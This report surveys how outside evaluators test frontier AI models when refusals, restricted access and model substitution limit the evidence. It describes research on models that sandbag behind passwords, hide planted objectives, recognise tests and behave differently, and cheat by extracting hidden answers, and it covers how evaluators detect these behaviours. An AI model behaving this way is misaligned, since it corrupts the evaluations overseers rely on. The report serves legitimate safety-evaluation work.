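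Even the 90% limit holds only if the ten wrong answers were unintentional. If the model gave them on purpose, its ability could be as high as 100%. Lucky guesses could make the 30% too high, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

### What 300 clean runs can show

When an evaluator wants to know how often the deployed product gives a dangerous answer, the safeguards are part of what the evaluator is measuring, so refusals count as results rather than missing data.

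Suppose the evaluator makes 300 independent runs and sees no dangerous answers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no dangerous answers. A rate of 1% may still be too high for a popular product, because it would mean 1,000 dangerous answers for every 100,000 such requests.

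The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the evaluator sampled. Running ten prompts 30 times each also makes 300 runs, but shows little about how the product would respond to an eleventh prompt. Attackers will look for any prompt that works, which may be nothing like the evaluator's.

A model may also behave differently in response to a trigger that is common in real use but rare in tests. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, an evaluator who sends 300 prompts has a 74% chance of never including it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such a model when the test is likely to include few triggers, even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. Real models may be easier to test than the worst case.

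### Finding hidden abilities

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued generally against relying on queries, because a model has too many possible inputs to search and auditors cannot study the filters separately from the model. They added that a developer who knows the test can improve the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. They concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had and get deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny.

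Researchers have since tested the argument on models with known hidden abilities or aims. The case for deeper access is strongest for hidden abilities.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that had undergone training meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal activity. In 64 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack.

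Prompt-based attacks sometimes recovered far less knowledge than attacks on the model itself. One removal method reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only query this version would probably have concluded that it no longer had the knowledge. Two of the prompt-based attacks used the model's gradients to find effective prompts, so a member of the public, without access to the gradients, might have recovered even less.

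These results come from one small model, and the researchers had removed its knowledge rather than trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning matched or beat an unpublished prompt-based attack from AISI on 60 of the 65 versions, a slightly weaker result. Customers who cannot fine-tune a closed model might still eventually find a prompt that works, and Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what such a prompt could recover.

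An earlier experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), used models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered these abilities without the password, even when the examples came from a narrow subject area. When good examples weren't available, rewarding the model for good answers often worked too, but less reliably.

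Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It labeled all three normal models as underperformers and wrote that it would deploy only Cedar, one of the two that did underperform.

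Cedar was hard to catch because its creators had trained it to imitate a weaker model. For example, the researchers gave it a list of furniture and musical instruments and asked how many were instruments. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given the password, but without it answered eight, after the sort of muddled reasoning a small model might produce.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They identified Cedar after training it on a single correct example, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that this kind of training restored the full performance of both underperformers. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been holding back.

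The contest does not cleanly compare black-box with white-box access. In the first phase, the testers could also use probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but the testers did not trust them enough to rely on them. The contest also involved only one team and a handful of models, too few to estimate a detection rate.

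### Finding hidden aims

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team limited to an API did not, while a team with the weights and training data did. Since the training data may have held useful clues, the result does not show how much the weights alone helped.

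AuditBench was a much larger comparison, and black-box tools did better in it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool used a second AI model to write varied passages of raw text for the target model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58% and needed no access to the target model's internals.

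White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

For someone with only a public chat window, 35.5% is a closer comparison than 58%, because the best black-box tools bypass the normal chat format, which consumer products generally do not allow. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of white-box tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

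Querying seems to work best when a model explains its decisions accurately. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. Some models gave accurate explanations, some gave none and others gave false ones. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. When the explanations were accurate, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that traced which inputs affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while most other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

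*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted biases. Auditors without white-box tools did better when the models openly used the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Public products that hide or summarise this reasoning therefore remove some of the auditor's best evidence.

Hidden aims are especially easy to miss when they are narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it was loyal to. Knowing what triggered the behaviour was not enough. Even when an automated auditor knew whom the model was loyal to, the results were hard to interpret, because one model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations.

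### The dispute over black-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on queries when testing for deception and loss of control. Apollo's main concern is that models are getting better at recognising tests. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo removed thoughts about being in a test from the written reasoning of the company's o3 model, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo added such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

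Evaluators may not be able to tell from transcripts that a model recognises a test. Apollo cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases but showed internal signs of recognising one in 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the developer can.

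Apollo tests models for the major developers and would benefit from the access it recommends. Its evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested is still convincing, but the AuditBench results suggest that access to activations may not help evaluators find what a model is hiding. For the chemistry and biology test, a helpful-only version would probably be more useful than activations, because refusals account for most of the missing evidence.

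Developers resist deeper access mainly because of trade secrets, privacy and security. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters may learn how to bypass them, and that evaluators who work with several developers could carry know-how between them. Setting up secure access also takes staff time. Apollo proposes running sensitive tests in isolated environments but leaves the technical details for researchers to work out. Offering only an API does not remove the risk, since Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use an API to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

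While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur take a more moderate position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), arguing that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Apollo's findings make that guarantee doubtful for models that recognise tests, but it is more reasonable for simpler systems, such as software that scores job applicants.

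Cen, Goyal and Ho later ran experiments that support treating these questions separately. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped most for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Deeper access helped most for catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from seeing one internal layer, and seeing more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

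### Which questions querying can answer

| What the evaluator wants to know | How well querying the public model answers it |
|---|---|
| How does the product respond to a certain kind of request? | Well, for similar prompts and until the developer changes the product |
| Does it treat groups of people differently? | Well, with enough queries |
| Does the model have a particular ability? | Well, if it demonstrates the ability |
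| Does it lack the ability? | Badly, because it may be refusing or underperforming |
| Can a determined attacker get past the safeguards? | Well if the evaluator succeeds, badly if every attempt fails |
| Does it have a hidden aim? | Badly, unless the aim affects ordinary conversations |

In the chemistry and biology example, if the 30 correct answers would give serious help to someone building a weapon, the evaluator can report a dangerous capability without access to the helpful-only model. But if the public model refuses almost every question, the evaluator will need a version that refuses less, or evidence from somewhere other than the public interface.

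## Can a different model be tested instead?

An evaluator who gets mostly refusals from the publicly deployed model may still be able to run the whole prescribed test on a stand-in model, which is a different model or version tested in its place. The score is direct evidence about the stand-in only, so the evaluator also needs a reason to think the deployed model would have scored about the same.

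### Five possible stand-ins

For the chemistry and biology test, the best substitute is a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. If the developer has only switched off the filters, the model's weights and knowledge are unchanged. A version with less refusal training has slightly different weights but probably knows nearly as much. Even a partial reduction in refusals narrows the range of possible scores. In the earlier example, refusals left the public model's ability between 30% and 90%. If a less guarded version refuses only 10 of the 100 questions and answers 65 correctly, its range is 65% to 75%. Its score is not a reliable estimate of the public model's ability if the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's knowledge, or if the public product has tools, such as web search, that the less guarded version lacks. Evaluators still need to test the public safeguards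 separately.

Outside evaluators often receive a pre-release checkpoint, which is a copy of the model that the developer saved before finishing work on it. According to miclchen, METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and the outside testers of GPT-4o worked with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Evaluators can closely estimate the released model's ability from a late checkpoint, but an early one can lack whatever the developer added afterwards, and miclchen warns that checkpoints may differ meaningfully from the public model. The evaluator should ask how much training came after the checkpoint, though it will usually have to trust the developer's answer.

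An earlier release is easier to get, but a bad result on it is more likely to hold for the newer model than a good one. If the older model has dangerous knowledge, the newer one probably has it too, unless the developer removed the subject from the training data. The newer model may also have acquired dangerous knowledge that the older one lacks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a misleading stand-in for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, because Astra solved it and Sol did not.

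Smaller models of the same family have the same problem, and their resemblance to the larger model can mislead evaluators. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 13 models and found that models of the same family wrote more alike than models of the same size. Its statistical test always told models from different families apart, but it distinguished the smallest Llama-3.1 model (8 billion parameters) from the 70-billion version only 75% of the time. Such models differ much more in ability than in prose. In benchmark runs reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored about 20% on a set of competition maths problems and the 70-billion version about 36%.

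The evaluator can take an open-weight model of similar general ability, remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and run the full prescribed test. The results are good evidence of what an attacker can already get for free. They are weaker evidence about the deployed model, because the two developers' training data may differ on the subject being tested. A company that filtered virology papers out of its data could have a model that matches a competitor's at coding but does far worse on questions about viruses.

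### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU Code of Practice lets developers treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model (Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 2, in the English text on the Future of Life Institute's site). The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks. If it qualifies, the developer does not have to find independent external evaluators for that risk.

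The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the developer has everything a full risk assessment would need, including the weights.
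3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

1. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk. Minor increases are acceptable if they do not materially raise the risk.
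3. There must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Where the developer lacks information or its measurements are uncertain, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. This suggests that a model that skipped part of its assessment cannot serve as the reference for the next one. Otherwise, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one.

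The date in the first condition is a weak point. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, and perhaps without anyone having run a test like the chemistry and biology one. The developer then has no earlier result to carry over, and can show only that the new model is about as capable as an old one whose risks it presumes are acceptable.

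The comparison also depends on which benchmarks are used. If both models score 95% on a saturated benchmark, the scores meet the condition even if the newer model is much more capable. The Code's requirement that benchmarks be "at least state-of-the-art" should rule out the worst cases.

### Could an outsider establish similarity?

An outside evaluator can run benchmarks on both public models, but refusals bias the comparison towards finding that the new model is safe. If both models know the same biology but the newer one refuses more of the questions, it scores lower and appears safer under the benchmark condition. To avoid this, the evaluator would need versions of both models with few safeguards, which is the access it lacks in the first place.

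The remaining conditions mostly depend on information that only the developer has. Someone who knows nothing about a model's training can easily report "no known differences", so the Code's safety margin for missing information matters. An outsider without inside information would need a margin so wide that the comparison could hardly support a claim of similar safety.

Disproving similarity is more feasible than proving it. If the new model, with its safeguards on, clearly outscores the reference model on a biology benchmark, the developer has to explain why the increase is too small to matter. The evaluator could send that result to the AI Office, but might have to guess which reference model the developer used, because the Code does not require developers to publish a summary of their report for a similarly safe model.

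### Predicting the missing result

An evaluator can predict how the deployed model, or target, would score on the missing test without assuming that a stand-in would get the same score. It runs the missing test on the stand-in and a common test on both models, then uses the relation between the two tests to predict the target's result. This report calls the method bridging. With only one stand-in, the evaluator has to guess how a difference between the two models' scores on the common test translates into a difference on the missing one. With several, it can estimate the relation between the tests and how closely models follow it.

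The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has results for eight earlier models on two tests. The common test consists of ordinary biology questions that none of the models refuses. The missing test consists of the expert questions, which the evaluator put to helpful-only versions of those models under earlier access agreements.

| Earlier model | Common test | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
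| A | 40% | 23% |
| B | 45% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 30% |
| D | 55% | 29% |
| E | 60% | 40% |
| F | 65% | 39% |
| G | 70% | 39% |
| H | 75% | 52% |

The straight line that best fits these points is

missing score = 0.8 × common score − 12,

and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the target scores 60% on the common test, the line predicts 36% on the missing one. The 95% prediction interval is

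36 ± 2.45 × 4 × √(1 + 1/8 + (60 − 57.5)²/1050),

or about 26% to 46%. Here 2.45 is the standard statistical multiplier for a line fitted to eight points, 57.5 is the average common score, and 1050 is the sum of the squared distances from that average. If the evaluation plan treats 50% as the danger level, the evaluator can report that the target is probably below it, provided that the target resembles the earlier models.

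If the target scores 95% on the common test, the line predicts 64%, with an interval of about 49% to 79%. The interval is wider because the target is further from the data, but it is still valid only if the line stays straight for 20 points beyond the best earlier model. The evaluator can't check this, because none of the eight earlier models scored in that range. The common test may be close to its ceiling, so that a slightly better model and a far better one both score about 95%. The developer may also have found a training method that improves expert troubleshooting faster than textbook knowledge. If the target's true score were 88%, it would fall outside the interval, and the evaluator could not have discovered this from the data.

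The evaluator can get some idea of this danger by leaving out the newest results and predicting them from the older ones. A line fitted to models A to G predicts 45% for model H, which actually scored 52%. The prediction is seven points too low, even though model H is only five points beyond the range of the data used to fit the line. New flagship models usually outscore their predecessors, so bridging is least reliable for the models that evaluators most want to test.

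The prediction can also be wrong inside the range. If the target refuses a tenth of the common questions and the evaluator marks those as wrong, a true score of 60% is recorded as about 54%, and the prediction falls from 36% to 31%. If the eight models all come from one developer, they may follow the line more closely than a rival's model would, which makes the interval too narrow.

The common test should also draw on much the same knowledge as the missing test, because general resemblance between models predicts little about how their scores on a particular test will compare. Gao and colleagues measured how much the outputs of different Llama services differed, and compared this with the gaps in the services' accuracy on a coding test. Differences in output accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

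### Is the public model the one that was tested?

All these comparisons assume that the evaluator knows which model is answering. A name in a product menu is poor evidence of that, especially if the evaluator buys access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that sold "GPT-5" at the official price, although its answers matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Using the developer's own API removes the reseller, but the developer may still have changed the model since the evaluator tested it.

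Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. They could also make other companies' models claim to be Llama by putting that claim in the system prompt.

The test that Gao and colleagues designed compares what the models write. The evaluator needs a reference, meaning a copy of the model whose identity it trusts, and then takes four steps:

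1. Send the same prompts to the reference and to the API several times each, with the same sampling settings.
2. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the average match within the reference answers, plus the average match within the API answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times, repeat the calculation, and see how often chance alone produces a value as large as the real one.

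If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as well as within them, and the result in step 3 is close to zero. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically caught changes such as heavy quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) about three times in four, with a median power of 77.4%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted either of two common levels of precision. Some were further from Meta's version than a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The results describe the services only as they were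 in 2024, and a mismatch could come from a software fault, a watermark or deliberate substitution.

Meta's published weights gave the researchers a trusted reference, which outsiders do not have for a closed model. The nearest equivalent is a set of answers collected when the evaluator knew which model it was testing. An evaluator with a pre-release checkpoint can save its answers to several hundred harmless prompts, then send the same prompts to the public model after launch. A match would support applying the earlier test results to the public model. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because a new system prompt could cause it as easily as further training. It would still give the evaluator a specific question to ask the developer.

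Cai and colleagues then looked at what a dishonest provider could do. When the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantised model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style also performed at chance, telling quantised versions from originals with about 50% accuracy. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log-probabilities (the token probabilities discussed earlier, on a logarithmic scale) gave a stronger signal, but many providers do not release them, and using them requires a reference copy. Secure hardware could prove which model ran, if the provider agreed to install it.

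Methods have improved since. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, account for the many legitimate ways honest providers run the same model. Their check detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests and kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that also estimates the share of requests a service sends to another model. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API, and caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services without a false alarm. Its probes are harmless and renewable, which should make them harder for a provider to recognise.

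These results don't settle the question for closed models. *KBF* uses the official API as its reference, so it cannot show whether that API serves the version evaluators saw before release. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that models with similar architectures or training can behave so much alike that output-only checks are often not robust. This problem probably applies to comparing a pre-release checkpoint with the released model, since the two are likely to be similar in these ways.

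### Silent changes during a test

A model can also change partway through an evaluation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token in each reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service would have about a 6% chance of changing during a four-week evaluation.

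The average may not apply to the leading closed models. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services in the study. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes. Their method cannot identify what changed. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned log-probabilities.

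A newer method needs only the text a model returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, so that its first word varies even at temperature zero. After a tiny change to the model, it starts giving the same word every time. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 services. In a separate run, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected users of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method fails where a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

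Some changes to a deployed model are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who ran a capability test in those weeks could have underestimated the model and seen no sign of a problem in the transcripts.

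The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this "degraded serving" in its July 2026 guidance. The causes it lists are quantisation, software bugs, wrongly formatted prompts and changes to the provider's settings, and it warns that overall scores may not reveal them.

Comparing results with published scores, as the network recommends, will catch a badly broken service but not a slightly weakened one. In benchmark runs by Cai and colleagues, quantising the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%, a difference too small to show up in a handful of exploratory questions. An evaluator can also run one of the cheaper identity checks at the start and end of the test, and repeat the affected runs if the model has changed in between.

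The network considers degraded serving a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves, as they would with an open-weight stand-in. A badly configured copy may score too low on the common test, the missing test or both, and that error affects the prediction for the target model.

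## Can the developer run the test while outsiders check it?

A developer that will not hand over its helpful-only model can still run the prescribed test on it and let outsiders check the work. Nobody then has to predict the model's score from a substitute, but the evaluator has to trust the developer for some of the evidence. How much depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it takes on trust |
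|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A formal statement | That the developer ran the test properly and reported it truthfully |
| Assurance checklist | Answers to the evaluator's own questions | That the answers are true, and that the developer knew enough to give them |
| Methodology review | The test's design, settings and results | That staff followed the design and reported every result |
| Transcript review | Prompts and answers, run by run | That the transcripts are complete and come from the right model |
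| Witnessed test | The runs as they happen | That the model on the developer's machines is the one it sells |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff | That the company has not kept anything relevant out of reach |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also lists replication, in which outsiders repeat the developer's test. That may require a nearly identical version of the model, which the evaluator lacks.

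### Attestations and checklists

In the chemistry and biology example, the weakest arrangement would be a statement signed by the developer that the helpful-only model scored below the danger level. The evaluator would not know how many questions the developer asked, how hard it tried to get good answers, or whether it ran the test several times and reported the lowest score. A statement that names the model version, number of runs and score would still be unverified, but the developer would find it harder to explain away if it proved false.

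A checklist lets the evaluator decide what the developer has to answer. METR used one when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR could query the model and read some of its written reasoning, but its results would have been misleading if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities or knew a much better way to use it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists the assumptions METR considered important and summarizes some of the answers.

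| METR's assumption | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
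| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results, and no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance |

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them significantly about its abilities, or to keep itself running outside human control. OpenAI's answers mattered most for the conclusion about deception. METR had not taken rigorous precautions against deliberate underperformance, so a sufficiently capable model could have faked its results. METR thought this would have required an unlikely leap in ability, and relied partly on background information from OpenAI to rule it out. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) confirms that the answers increased its confidence in the measurements. If one of the answers had been false, the scores would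 still have been genuine, but METR would have had less reason to believe they reflected the model's full ability.

METR did not publish the full exchange. Lucas Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the redactions included further details and specific language from the checklist, and that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

METR asked for similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI added that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

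The wording of a checklist matters a lot, because a developer that never looked for a problem can truthfully answer that it has "no known evidence" of one. METR guarded against this in at least one item of the checklist it sent to Anthropic in 2025, which is printed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked Anthropic to confirm both that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it. METR also asked whether training had silently reduced a relevant ability, whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and whether some abilities required tools or settings that METR had not received.

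For the chemistry and biology test, the evaluator could ask whether the developer removed the subject from the training data, whether the reported score came from the helpful-only version, and whether any employee had seen the model do better than that score suggests.

Anthropic's answers are confidential, but METR describes how one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, which led to revisions in its risk report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but METR would have relied on it had it not asked for details.

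METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to let employees read the answers, and got permission to interview employees who had not yet read them. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one volunteer and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is too few to confirm a whole checklist, but more would be an easy way to find careless or false answers.

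### The gpt-oss methodology review

OpenAI used a methodology review in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company itself fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, focusing on biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders reviewed the method.

According to METR (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. The reviewers had no gpt-oss results to check at that stage, so they were judging the method OpenAI planned to use on gpt-oss. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

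OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
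|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count is nine. The difference may be a request that METR classed as only partly addressed.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so its result could determine whether a later model counted as highly dangerous. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data to make the training more like the test.

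METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by inability, which is the main difficulty in the chemistry and biology example. OpenAI published results for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing.

OpenAI implemented fewer of the proposals for additional evaluations. It gave METR reasons for each recommendation it did not adopt and covered them in an appendix to the gpt-oss model card. The most important open question was what result would make OpenAI classify a model as "High" capability, the level its safety framework treats as a serious risk. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without that information, reviewers can judge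 whether a test was well designed but not whether the developer drew the right conclusion from the score.

METR concluded from the published paper, without repeating the experiments, that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch mistakes in carrying out a test. METR might never have known, for example, if someone at OpenAI had used the wrong settings in a fine-tuning run.

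In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to use methodology reviews wherever access or infrastructure makes it impractical for outsiders to run a test. That reasoning is weak for the chemistry and biology test, which needs only queries. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI let a panel of outside specialists try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. An evaluator offered a methodology review instead could cite this precedent and ask for the same access.

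### Reading the transcripts

A final score can depend heavily on decisions that reviewers can see only in the transcripts. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A reviewer given only one of them would not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

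Evaluators need both software and people to read transcripts on this scale. For GPT-5, METR had a monitor based on o4-mini review 789 runs, and the monitor found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. People who read transcripts found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach in response. In one run, it correctly identified which METR task it was working on.

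In the chemistry and biology example, the developer could ask its helpful-only model the evaluator's questions and return the answers for outside specialists to grade. This would restore much of the prescribed test. The evaluator would still have to trust that the answers came from the right model, that the developer had tried hard enough to elicit good ones, and that it had sent all of them.

If the answers are too numerous or too sensitive to hand over in full, the evaluator should choose which ones to read. Suppose the developer has 400 transcripts and 20 of them contain dangerous answers. A random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20, but a developer that picks the sample itself can leave them all out. The evaluator therefore needs a complete list of runs to draw from, ideally one that the developer's systems created automatically during the test.

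### Watching the test on site

Transcripts from the chemistry and biology test could be dangerous, which may be a good reason for the developer to keep them on site. The evaluator can instead visit the developer, bringing questions the developer has not seen. The developer's staff load the helpful-only model and switch off the filters, and the evaluator watches each run and marks the answers there. The developer then cannot prepare the model for particular questions or drop a bad run unnoticed. But without secure hardware or some other technical proof, the evaluator cannot tell by watching whether the weights belong to the model on sale.

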